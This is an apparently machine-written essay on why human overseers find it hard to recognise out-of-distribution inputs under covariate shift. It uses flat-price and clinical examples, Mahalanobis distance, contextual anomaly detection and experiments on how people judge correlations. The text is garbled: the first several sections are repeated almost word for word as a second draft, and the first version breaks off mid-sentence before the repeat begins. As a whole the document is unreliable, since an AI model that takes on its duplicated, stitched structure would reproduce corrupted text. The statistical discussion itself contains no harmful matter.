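# Why people struggle to identify out-of-distribution inputs when a model is deployed under covariate shift

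## What covariate shift is and what a human overseer is asked to notice

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a predictive model receives in use are distributed differently from those in its training data, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A model can err badly on inputs unlike its training data without any sign of this in its output. Machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) put it in *Failing Loudly*. Many organisations therefore have a human overseer, who sees the model's output and may accept, change or reject it before a decision is made. A precise description of this job helps explain why people often do it badly.

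A program that predicts the sale price of a flat might use floor area, building age and distance to the nearest station as its input values, which are called features or covariates. A developer gives a learning algorithm the records of thousands of past sales, and the algorithm picks, from a family of candidate formulas, the one whose predictions are closest on average to the recorded prices. The training distribution is how the feature values, singly and in combination, are spread across those records. If nearly all the flats measured between 30 and 90 square metres, the training distribution is dense in that range and almost empty at 200.

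Let x be the features of a flat and y its price, and let p be the distribution in the training data and q the distribution in use. Covariate shift means that q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y|x) = p(y|x), where y|x reads "y given x". This would happen if the agency that uses the program started to take on larger flats in the same city. The mix of flats would change, but a flat of any given description would fetch the same price as before.

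Covariate shift is easy to confuse with two other kinds of change. In label shift, the distribution of outcomes changes while the features that go with each outcome stay the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter but produces the same symptoms. In concept drift, p(y|x) changes, as when mortgage rates rise and the same flat sells for less. A real case can involve more than one kind of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alert model because the pandemic had changed the patients and the alerts had become spurious. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the failure to changed patient demographics, which sounds like covariate shift, but adds that the relation between fevers and bacterial sepsis had also changed, which is concept drift.

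Without outcomes, probably no one on the ward could have told which it was, because the inputs alone can show that the mix has changed but not that everything else has stayed the same. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) notes that covariate shift is the only kind of shift people can identify when they lack the true answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that users typically cannot verify the other half of the definition, an unchanged p(y|x).

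### Why a good model errs where its data were thin

Under covariate shift, the relation the model had to learn stays the same, so the model does not necessarily fail. In the idealised case where the family of candidate formulas contains the true relation and the training data are plentiful, the fitted model also predicts optimally on the new mix of inputs. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) take this result from the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. Problems arise when the family is too simple to contain the true relation, which statisticians call misspecification.

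Suppose the true price of a flat is 5,000 euros for each square metre up to 100, and 3,000 for each one beyond. A straight line fits the small flats perfectly, but for a flat of 200 square metres it predicts a million euros when the true price is 800,000. This error has little effect on the usual accuracy score. If one flat in a thousand in the test data is that large, an error of 200,000 euros adds only 200 to the average error. If the agency moves into large flats until they make up a fifth of its business, the same model's error on those flats adds 40,000 euros to the average.

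Dockès and colleagues argue against assuming that a simpler model is safer under covariate shift. They trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict whether a person smoked, and tested them on 9,000. Models trained on younger participants did worse on older ones, but a flexible model beat a linear one with or without the shift.

Even a flexible model still has little or no training data where p(x) is close to zero. Many curves fit the training records equally well but differ in that region, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them. A related failure can occur well inside a model's intended range of use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that a model may never learn because so few training images contain it.

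The standard statistical remedy has the same limit. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, for a misspecified model and a large sample, the best correction is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that cases common in use but rare in training count for more. Where p(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite and there are no training examples to weight. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset made up only of men. No weighting can turn it into a sample of the general population, so somebody has to recognise inputs that the training data doesn't cover when they arrive.

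### Whose outlier?

An out-of-distribution input, or outlier, is an input x that is very improbable under the training distribution (p(x) ≈ 0). Its opposite is an in-distribution input, or inlier. Whether an input is an outlier depends only on the model's training distribution, not on what the overseer finds unusual. An input can be an outlier even when every value in it looks ordinary, because two of the values rarely occur together or because a feature calculated from them is extreme. The next section discusses these cases.

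Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite, controlled training distribution, only a lifetime of varied experience. To compare people with image classifiers, they therefore had to build a separate human scale, which measures how far people's accuracy on a distorted picture falls below their accuracy on clean ones. The models were typically more accurate than people on the pictures people found easiest, while people often did better on heavily blurred ones. How hard an input feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how far it lies from a model's data.

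An input can be familiar to the overseer but rare in the training data, or the other way around. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter "Environment and Distribution Shift", describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as its healthy comparison group. A healthy man of seventy is an ordinary patient to a doctor, but the classifier's training data would have included almost no one like him. A model trained on records pooled from many hospitals, on the other hand, may have had thousands of examples of a condition that a particular doctor has never seen, and that doctor would be suspicious of a prediction with plenty of data behind it.

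Practical advice can blur the distinction between patients who are unusual for the clinic and patients who are unusual in the model's training data. Finlayson and colleagues ask frontline clinicians to report patients whose demographics differ from those their own service commonly sees, such as visitors from another country. This rule is sensible if the model was trained on patients like the clinic's. Otherwise, clinicians will be comparing patients with the wrong population, and the clinic's regular patients may be the ones who differ most from the training data. Finlayson and colleagues add that a description of the development population is typically available in a publication or an information sheet. A clinician who reads it will learn the range of ages, for example, but probably not which blood pressures occurred at which ages.

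### Single inputs and whole streams

An overseer asked to notice a shift may have to recognise either that a single input is an outlier or that the inputs as a whole no longer resemble the training data. Rabanser and colleagues treat the problem as anomaly detection when there is one new example, and as a two-sample test of whether the training distribution p(x) equals the deployment distribution q(x) when there is a batch. Most of the methods they study for that test compare whole distributions and do not classify individual inputs.

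A stream of inputs can shift without containing a single outlier. If flats built before 1900 make up 5 per cent of the training sales and their share of new listings rises to 15 per cent, no individual old flat is unusual, because the model was trained on plenty of them. An agent who prices twenty flats a week will now see an average of three old ones instead of one. But three or more would turn up by chance in about one week in thirteen even without a shift, so a single week is weak evidence, and the agent can accumulate more only by keeping count. An outlier can also appear without a shift, as when one very unusual listing arrives in an unchanged market.

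An outlier calls for correcting one prediction, while a shifted stream may call for retraining or withdrawing the model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a corresponding distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, and systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift over many cases. Finlayson and colleagues ask frontline clinicians to do some of both, by reporting unfamiliar patients and flagging models that begin to predict too high or too low.

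### Why a person has the job at all

Overseers examine a model's inputs because they often can't yet measure its errors. A flat's sale price, for example, may not be known until months after the model predicts it. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues write, the true answers are often delayed, costly or missing altogether. They cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the American drug regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Where monitoring exists, clinicians often do it manually and sporadically, and they may detect a decline in performance only after it has done significant harm.

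Software can compare inputs with the training data, and a later section looks at how well it does so. The differences it flags may not matter, because distributions shift constantly and many of the shifts are harmless. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (Olson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for keeping people involved: someone must decide whether the data have changed enough to matter, people sometimes find local shifts that algorithms miss, and a person is often needed to trace the cause and repair it. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on automatic monitoring, treats it as a harmful shift when a hospital starts using a tool on patients much older than those in its training data. A program that reports only that the inputs are different does not show whether the shift is harmful.

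Human overseers are also given responsibility for what a system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to several older practices, including aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, and autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts. Institutions also want somebody to answer for the result, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A person can be given these responsibilities without being able to spot the errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

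### The four steps

To correct a model's error on an outlier, an overseer must know the training distribution, notice that the input departs from it, judge whether the departure affects the prediction, and then correct by the right amount. Gaube and colleagues derive a similar sequence from the psychology of signal detection. They ask whether the overseer has the relevant information, detects it, interprets it correctly, and can then intervene.

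To correct the million-euro prediction for the flat of 200 square metres, the agent first has to know that the program learned from flats of 30 to 90 square metres, though the agent has probably never seen that dataset. The agent then has to notice that this flat falls outside that range, perhaps on a busy afternoon and among a dozen other features. Next, the agent has to judge whether the difference makes the prediction wrong. An unusual front door colour would not, but large flats fetch less per square metre, so the prediction is too high. Finally, the agent has to lower it by about 200,000 euros. Taking off only 20,000 would leave most of the error, and taking off 500,000 would create a bigger one.

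An overseer who fails at any step fails at the whole task. If the chance of success at each step is 80 per cent, given success at the one before, an overseer completes all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Overseers can also make the opposite mistake, taking an inlier for an outlier, and may then overrule a correct prediction.

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for disagreement between the model and their own clinical judgement, which requires no knowledge of the training data. Similarly, an estate agent who has sold many large flats can tell that an estimate of a million euros is absurd without knowing how the program reached it. But this check is only as reliable as the overseer's own estimate, and a disagreement does not show whether the model or the overseer is wrong. It helps least in tasks where people wanted a model because their own judgement was weak.

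### The expectation that people would cope better

Many researchers reasonably expected people to do well under covariate shift. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) observed that experiments on people working with AI had usually drawn their test cases from the same distribution as the training data, where the model performs best and people can add little. On outliers, the model's learned patterns may no longer apply, while "humans might be robust against distribution shift". They predicted that people would notice more of the model's mistakes on such examples and accept fewer of them. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection*, a primer on cancer screening, similarly says that medical practitioners "can subconsciously adapt" to changing patients, while models need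 monitoring and updates.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show theoretically that a decision maker can combine a model's judgments with a person's for a guaranteed gain when their errors are negatively correlated, meaning that they tend to err in opposite directions. Because people and models learn from such different material, we might hope that their errors differ in this way. Byun and Wilder also report, however, that people routinely fail to realise such gains in practice.

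The weak point in the optimistic argument is, I would suggest to any reader tempted by it, a slide between two abilities.

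## What covariate shift is and what a human overseer is asked to notice

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs between training and use, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A model can err badly on inputs unlike its training data without any sign of the error in its output. As Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) put it in *Failing Loudly*, machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". Many organisations therefore appoint a human overseer, who sees the model's output and may accept, change or reject it before a decision is made, but people often do this job badly.

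A program that predicts the sale price of a flat might use floor area, the age of the building and the distance to the nearest station as inputs, which statisticians call features or covariates. A developer gives a learning algorithm the records of thousands of past sales, and the algorithm picks, from a family of candidate formulas, the one whose predictions are closest on average to the recorded prices. The training distribution is how the feature values are spread across those records, both individually and in combination. If nearly all the flats measured between 30 and 90 square metres, the training distribution is dense in that range and almost empty at 200.

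Here x is the features of a flat, y is its price, p is the distribution in the training data, and q is the distribution in use. Covariate shift means that q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y|x) = p(y|x), where y|x is read "y given x". For example, if the agency that uses the program started to take on larger flats in the same city, the mix of flats would change, but a flat of any given description would still sell for the same price as before.

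Covariate shift is easy to confuse with two other kinds of change. In label shift, the distribution of outcomes changes while the distribution of features for each outcome stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. In concept drift, p(y|x) itself changes, as when mortgage rates rise and the same flat sells for less.

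Real cases do not always fit one category. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis-alert model because its alerts had become spurious. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure to changes in patient demographics during the pandemic, which sounds like covariate shift. They add that the relation between fevers and bacterial sepsis had also changed, which is concept drift.

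Without outcomes, probably no one on the ward could have told which kind of shift it was. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, note that covariate shift is the only kind people can identify when they lack the true answers. Dolin and colleagues add that users typically cannot verify the other half of the definition, an unchanged p(y|x). An overseer who sees only the inputs can therefore detect that their mix has changed but can't confirm that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

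### Why a good model errs where its data were thin

Covariate shift leaves the relation the model had to learn unchanged. In the idealised case where the family of candidate formulas contains that relation and the training data are plentiful, the fitted model also predicts optimally on the new mix of inputs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) cites the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira for this result. Problems arise when the family is too simple to contain the true relation, which statisticians call misspecification.

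Suppose that price rises by 5,000 euros for each square metre up to 100, and by 3,000 for each one beyond. A straight line fits the small flats perfectly, but it puts a flat of 200 square metres at a million euros when the true figure is 800,000. If one flat in a thousand in the test data is that large, this 200,000-euro error adds only 200 euros to the average error, the usual measure of accuracy. If the agency moves into large flats until they make up a fifth of its business, the same error adds 40,000 euros, even though the model hasn't changed.

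Dockès and colleagues argue against assuming that a simpler model is safer under covariate shift. They trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000. Models trained on younger participants did worse on older ones, but a flexible model beat a linear one with or without this shift in age.

However, even a flexible model has little or no data to learn from where p(x) is close to zero. Many curves that fit the training records equally well diverge there, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them. A related failure can occur well inside a model's intended range of use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that a model may never learn because so few training images contain it.

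The standard statistical remedy has the same limit. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for a misspecified model and a large sample, the best correction is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that cases common in use but rare in training count for more. Where p(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite and the method cannot be applied, so somebody has to recognise such an input when it arrives. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset made up only of men, which no weighting can turn into a sample of the general population.

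### Whose outlier?

An out-of-distribution input, or outlier, is an input x that is very improbable under the training distribution (p(x) ≈ 0). Its opposite is an in-distribution input, or inlier. An input whose values all look ordinary can still be an outlier, because two of them rarely occur together or because a feature calculated from them is extreme. The next section covers these cases. The definition depends only on the model's data, not on what the overseer finds unusual.

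That sense comes from a lifetime of varied experience, since people have no finite, controlled training distribution. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and therefore compares people with image classifiers using a separate human scale, which measures how far people's accuracy on distorted pictures falls below their accuracy on clean ones. The human scale differs from the models' scale, so how hard an input feels to a person is a poor guide to how far it lies from a model's data. The models were typically more accurate than people on the pictures that people found easiest, while people often did better than the models on heavily blurred ones.

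An input can look ordinary to the overseer but be rare in the model's training data, or the reverse. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as its healthy comparison group. A healthy seventy-year-old man is an ordinary patient to a doctor, but the classifier's training data would have included almost no one like him. Conversely, a model trained on records from many hospitals may have had thousands of examples of a condition that a particular doctor has never seen, and that doctor would distrust a prediction supported by plenty of data.

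Practical advice can confuse patients who are unusual for the clinic with patients who are unusual for the model. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues ask frontline clinicians to report patients whose demographics differ from those their own service commonly sees, such as visitors from another country. That is sensible if the model was trained on patients like the clinic's. If it was trained on a different population, the clinician is making the wrong comparison, and the patients least like the training data may be the ones the clinic sees most often. The letter says that a description of the development population is typically available in a publication or an information sheet. A clinician who reads it will learn, for example, the range of ages, but probably not which ages went with which blood pressures.

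### Single inputs and whole streams

An overseer asked to notice a shift may face either of two tasks, recognising that a single input is an outlier or recognising that the stream of inputs as a whole no longer resembles the training data. Rabanser and colleagues treat the problem as anomaly detection when there is a single new example, and as a two-sample test of whether p(x) = q(x) when there is a batch. Most of the methods they study for that test compare whole distributions and do not classify individual cases.

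The distribution of inputs can shift without any single input being an outlier. Suppose flats built before 1900 make up 5 per cent of the training sales, but their share of new listings rises to 15 per cent. No old flat is unusual on its own, since the model learned from plenty of them. An agent who prices twenty flats a week will now see an average of three old ones instead of one. But three or more would turn up by chance in about one week in thirteen even if nothing had changed, so a single week is weak evidence, and the agent would need to keep count over several weeks to detect the shift. A very unusual listing can also appear when the market hasn't changed at all.

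The remedies also differ, since an outlier calls for correcting one prediction, while a shifted stream may call for retraining or withdrawing the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift over many cases. Finlayson and colleagues ask the same frontline clinicians to do some of both, by reporting unfamiliar patients and flagging models that begin to predict too high or too low.

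### Why a person has the job at all

If the true outcomes were available, an overseer could measure the model's errors directly instead of examining its inputs. But a flat's price becomes known only when it is sold, perhaps months after the prediction, and in medicine, Dolin and colleagues write, the true answers are often late, costly or missing. They cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the American drug regulator, the FDA, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Where monitoring exists, clinicians often do it manually and sporadically, and by the time they detect a decline, the model may already have done significant harm.

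Software can flag inputs that differ from the training data, and a later section covers how well it does this. But distributions shift constantly and many shifts are harmless, so a flag alone doesn't show whether there is a problem. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on automatic monitoring, classes it as harmful when a hospital starts using a tool on much older patients than those it was trained on. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, give three reasons for keeping people involved: someone must decide whether the data have changed enough to matter, people sometimes find local problems that algorithms miss, and it often takes a person to trace the cause and fix it.

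Human overseers are also given responsibility for what a system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to several older practices, including aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, and autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts. Institutions want somebody to answer for the result, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People can be given these responsibilities whether or not they can spot the system's errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

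### The four steps

To correct a model's error on an outlier, an overseer must know the training distribution, notice that the input departs from it, judge whether the departure affects the prediction, and correct the prediction by the right amount. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar sequence from the psychology of signal detection. They ask whether the overseer has the relevant information, detects it, interprets it correctly and can then intervene.

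To correct the million-euro prediction for the 200-square-metre flat, the agent first has to know that the program learned from flats of 30 to 90 square metres, though the agent has probably never seen that dataset. The agent then has to notice that this flat falls outside that range, perhaps during a busy afternoon and among a dozen other features. Next, the agent has to judge how the difference affects the prediction. An unusual front door colour would not matter, but large flats fetch less per square metre, so the prediction is too high. Finally, the agent has to lower it by about 200,000 euros. Taking off only 20,000 would leave most of the error, and taking off 500,000 would create a larger one.

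An overseer has to succeed at every step. One who succeeds at each of the four steps 80 per cent of the time, given success at the one before, completes all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). An overseer who makes the opposite error and mistakes an inlier for an outlier may overrule a correct prediction.

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for disagreement between the model and their own clinical judgement, which requires no knowledge of the training data. Similarly, an estate agent who has sold many large flats will find a predicted price of a million euros absurd without knowing how the program produced it. But this check is only as good as the overseer's own estimate, and a disagreement does not show whether the model or the overseer is wrong. It helps least in tasks where people wanted a model because their own judgement was weak.

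### The expectation that people would cope better

Many researchers expected people to do well on out-of-distribution inputs. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, observed that experiments on people working with AI had usually drawn their test cases from the same distribution as the training data, where the model performs best and people have little to add. On outliers, the model's learned patterns may no longer apply, while "humans might be robust against distribution shift". They therefore predicted that people would spot more of the model's mistakes on outliers and go along with fewer of them. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection*, a primer on cancer screening, makes a similar argument that medical practitioners "can subconsciously adapt" to changing conditions,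 while models need monitoring and updates.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows theoretically that a decision maker can combine a model's judgements with a person's for a guaranteed gain when their errors are negatively correlated, meaning that the two tend to err in opposite directions. Their errors might be of this kind because people and models learn from such different material. Byun and Wilder also note that in practice people routinely fail to realise such gains.

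The optimistic argument conflates the ability to handle unusual cases with the ability to recognise which cases fall outside a model's training data. A doctor may diagnose an unusual patient well by reasoning from physiology and still not know whether the patient is unusual for the model. The first two of the four steps require that knowledge of the model's data. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists recognising when an AI system extrapolates beyond its training data among the essential competencies of clinicians, and reports that the skills they would need to evaluate a model independently are seldom required or tested.

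## How an unusual case can be made of ordinary values

An overseer checking whether an input is an outlier will probably compare each value separately with its normal range. This finds a flat with an unusual size, such as 200 square metres, but misses one whose values are all ordinary and rarely occur together. When a model has many features, this method also flags most ordinary flats. It can also fail when a developer has calculated some features from other data, because the model may receive an extreme value even though the overseer sees only ordinary ones.

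### Two values that rarely occur together

Suppose a program prices flats from floor area and yearly heating cost. In its training data, floor area averages 60 square metres with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, and heating cost averages 900 euros with a standard deviation of 200. Both follow a normal distribution, in which about 95 per cent of values lie within two standard deviations of the average. Larger flats tend to cost more to heat, and the correlation between the two features is 0.9, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

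A newly listed flat measures 82.5 square metres and costs 600 euros a year to heat. Its area is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its heating cost is 1.5 below. About 13 per cent of flats are at least that far from the average area, and the same share are at least that far from the average heating cost, so an overseer who checks each value separately will pass both. Yet the flats in the training data that cost 600 euros a year to heat average only about 40 square metres.

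The oddity is easier to calculate with standardised values, which come from subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The listing becomes the point (1.5, −1.5). With a correlation of 0.9, a flat at 1.5 for area has an expected heating value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and actual values vary around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The listing's −1.5 is 2.85 below the expected value, or about 6.5 of these smaller standard deviations. In euros, a flat of this size should cost about 1,170 to heat, with a standard deviation of about 87. The listing is a conditional outlier, an input in which a value is ordinary by itself but very unusual given the value of another feature.

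Statisticians often measure how far a whole input lies from the centre of the data with the Mahalanobis distance, D, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of feature values, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. With a single feature, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With two standardised features, Σ has ones on its diagonal and the correlation ρ in the other two places, and multiplying out gives

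D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For the listing, the numerator is 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55 and the denominator is 0.19, so D² is 45. A flat at (1.5, 1.5), which is just as large but has a correspondingly high heating cost, has a numerator of 0.45 and a D² of about 2.4.

If the data are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, the share of ordinary inputs with a D² above c is e^(−c/2). About 31 per cent of ordinary flats therefore have a higher D² than the large flat with the matching heating cost. One per cent have a D² above 9.2, which makes 9.2 a natural cutoff, and about one in six billion is above 45.

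The distance depends on ρ, the correlation between area and heating cost. For the point (1.5, −1.5), the formula reduces to D² = 4.5/(1 − ρ). If the two features were uncorrelated, D² would be 4.5 and the listing would be no cause for concern. At a correlation of 0.5, D² would be 9, just inside the cutoff. An overseer who knows the normal range of both features also needs to know how strongly they are correlated in the training data to tell whether this flat is an outlier.

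### Normal ranges that depend on context

Computer scientists have studied this problem for about two decades as conditional or contextual anomaly detection. In *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) separated the attributes whose values can indicate an anomaly from "environmental" attributes, which a user would never consider suspicious in themselves but which change what to expect of the others. They asked users to divide the attributes using their knowledge of the domain. They wanted to avoid flagging unremarkable cases because people stop using software that keeps doing so.

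Doctors arrived at a similar idea earlier. They compare a child's height with the heights of children of the same age and sex. Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) describe the standard calculation in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*. It predicts a measurement from its context, then divides the difference between the actual and predicted values by the typical error. A common threshold for concern is 2. The researchers also simulated girls' heights from World Health Organization growth curves, with many more young girls than older ones, and ran a standard detector that looks for sparse regions in the data as a whole. The detector missed girls who were far too tall or too short for their age, and flagged others only because the data included few girls of that age.

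The second kind of flag may be a useful warning to someone overseeing a predictive model, because a model that has seen few eleven-year-olds may predict badly for them even when their height is normal. Bindini and colleagues count this flag as a mistake, since being eleven is not an anomaly, so conditional anomaly detection covers only part of what an overseer has to notice. They partly address this by giving each score an interval that widens where the data contain few similar cases. For example, a set of heart measurements may include no overweight children, and then nobody can say with confidence what is normal for them.

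The spread around the expected value can also vary with context. If heating costs vary more among large flats than among small ones, a gap of 200 euros from the expected cost is more unusual for a small flat. A calculation that uses one standard deviation for all flats will make large flats seem more unusual than they are, and small flats less so.

*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) reports that a model conditioned on context consistently beat the same kind of model without it on data from finance, cybersecurity, demographics and network intrusion. To use context in the same way, a person would have to remember what range of values is normal in each context.

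### How well people judge a correlation

In an experiment by Well, Boyce and colleagues (1988), reported in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables*, 40 undergraduates studied 60 pairs of two-digit numbers for each of three companies. Each pair gave an employee's commuting distance and work efficiency, and the correlation between the two was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Half the students only looked at the pairs. The other half looked at the first 30, then predicted efficiency from distance for the other 30, seeing the answer after each prediction. All the students then rated the strength of the relation from 0 to 100.

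The students rated the correlations inaccurately. Those who had only looked gave almost the same average rating to a correlation of 0.6 as to one of 0.1, and 15 of the 40 students put at least one pair of companies in the wrong order or rated them as tied. The predictions were much better. The slope of a student's predictions is how much the predicted efficiency changed with distance. The average slopes were close to the best possible ones, which here equal the correlations. The last column of the table, which is not from the experiment, gives the squared Mahalanobis distance of the point (1.5, −1.5) at each correlation.

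| Correlation | Average rating, looking only | Average rating, after predicting | Average slope of predictions | D² of (1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 29 | 0.07 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 42 | 0.65 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 61 | 0.81 | 45 |

The ratings are hard to interpret because, as Well and colleagues point out, it isn't obvious that a correlation of 0.9 should be rated 90. One reasonable measure is how much knowing one value narrows the range of the other. By that measure, 0.9 should be rated 56, which is about what the students gave it. But 0.6 should be rated only 20 and 0.1 less than 1, so the students still judged weak and moderate relations to be more alike than they are. The point (1.5, −1.5) is unremarkable at a correlation of 0.1 but beyond the 99 per cent cutoff at 0.6.

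The students' predictions are more encouraging for human oversight, because someone who knows roughly what heating cost to expect for a given floor area has most of what they need to catch the listing. But individual predictions were noisy, even though the students had just studied 30 examples, had only two columns of numbers to read, could take as long as they liked, and saw the right answer after each prediction. When the correlation in the data was 0.6, their predictions correlated only 0.38 with the true values. An estate agent has usually seen none of the training records and has other features to read as well.

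Graphs help people notice unusual combinations of ordinary values. *Visualization as a stimulus domain for vision science* describes experiments in which people see two scatterplots side by side and pick the one with the higher correlation. The experimenter adjusts the difference between the plots until people are right about 75 per cent of the time. The smallest difference people can notice shrinks steadily as the correlation rises. Rensink (2016), in *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, found that people performed about as well with 25 dots as with 100. So people perceive a strong relation quite precisely once it is plotted. On a plot of area against heating cost, the odd listing would sit well away from the cloud of dots, but each plot shows only one pair of features.

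### Fifty features

Suppose a model has 50 features that are normally distributed and, for simplicity, independent. The chance that a single value lies within two standard deviations of its mean is 95.45 per cent. The chance that all 50 do is 0.9545⁵⁰, or just under 10 per cent. About 90 per cent of ordinary cases therefore have at least one value that looks odd, and the average case has two or three. An overseer who investigates every odd value will investigate nearly every case, and one who concludes from experience that odd values usually mean nothing will be correct.

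The overseer could raise the threshold to about 3.3 standard deviations so that only 5 per cent of ordinary cases are flagged. A value 3 standard deviations from the mean would then pass, although values that extreme occur in fewer than three cases in a thousand.

A real outlier can pass every check. If all 50 values in a case are 1.5, none is beyond 2, so by the simple rule the case looks cleaner than most. When features are independent, D² is the sum of the squared standardised values, here 50 × 2.25 = 112.5. Among ordinary cases, D² has an average of 50, the number of features, and a variance of twice that, so its standard deviation is 10. This case is more than six standard deviations above the average, and about one ordinary case in a million has a D² that high.

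In that case the overseer has all the necessary evidence but discards most of it. A value of 1.5 is slightly unusual, and 50 such values together make a very unusual case, but a cutoff applied to each value records all of them as normal. Counting the values beyond 1.5 in either direction would help, because an ordinary case has about seven out of 50. Adding values up doesn't help with the flat that is expensive in area and cheap in heating, because neither value shows any sign of the problem on its own.

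In *Flow-CAD*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) show the same contrast in software. They planted anomalies in 20 real tables by shifting some values in randomly chosen rows, and compared 14 detectors. One detector builds a separate histogram for each column and adds up the results. On a table of liver patients, where each anomaly had eight shifted values, it scored 0.99 out of 1 and beat every other detector. On a table of Parkinson's patients, where only two values had shifted and 20 others supplied the context, it scored 0.02, no better than chance, while their own contextual method scored 0.98. The anomalies were artificial, so the scores may not carry over to natural ones. But the scores suggest that checking values separately can work well when many have shifted far, provided the results are added up.

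An overseer who wants to catch odd combinations must at least check pairs of features, and 50 features make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. At five seconds a pair, checking one case takes an hour and 42 minutes. It would also produce false alarms, because about 12 pairs in an ordinary case would exceed a 99 per cent cutoff. Software can calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², for all 50 features at once, but the total can stay below its cutoff even when one pair is odd. If one pair contributed 15, well over its own cutoff of 9.2, and the other 48 features contributed their average of 48, the total would be 63, below the 99 per cent cutoff of about 76 for 50 features.

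Even checking every pair of values may not be enough. Li and colleagues give the example of a plant that records its operating mode, pressure and temperature. The pressure and temperature can each be typical for the mode while their combination is unusual. They then built an artificial test in which each row has three measurements, each positive or negative, and a label for one of two contexts. Rows with an even number of negative measurements belong to one context, and rows with an odd number belong to the other. Any one or two of the measurements have the same distribution in both contexts, so a row with the wrong label can be detected only by considering all three measurements and the label together.

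Their method gave the mislabelled version of a row the higher anomaly score every time. A version that scored each measurement separately was right half the time, no better than guessing. They also show that no method of that kind could be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Within each group of four rows, the differences between its scores for the wrong and the right label must add up to zero, so if it gets three rows right, it must get the fourth wrong.

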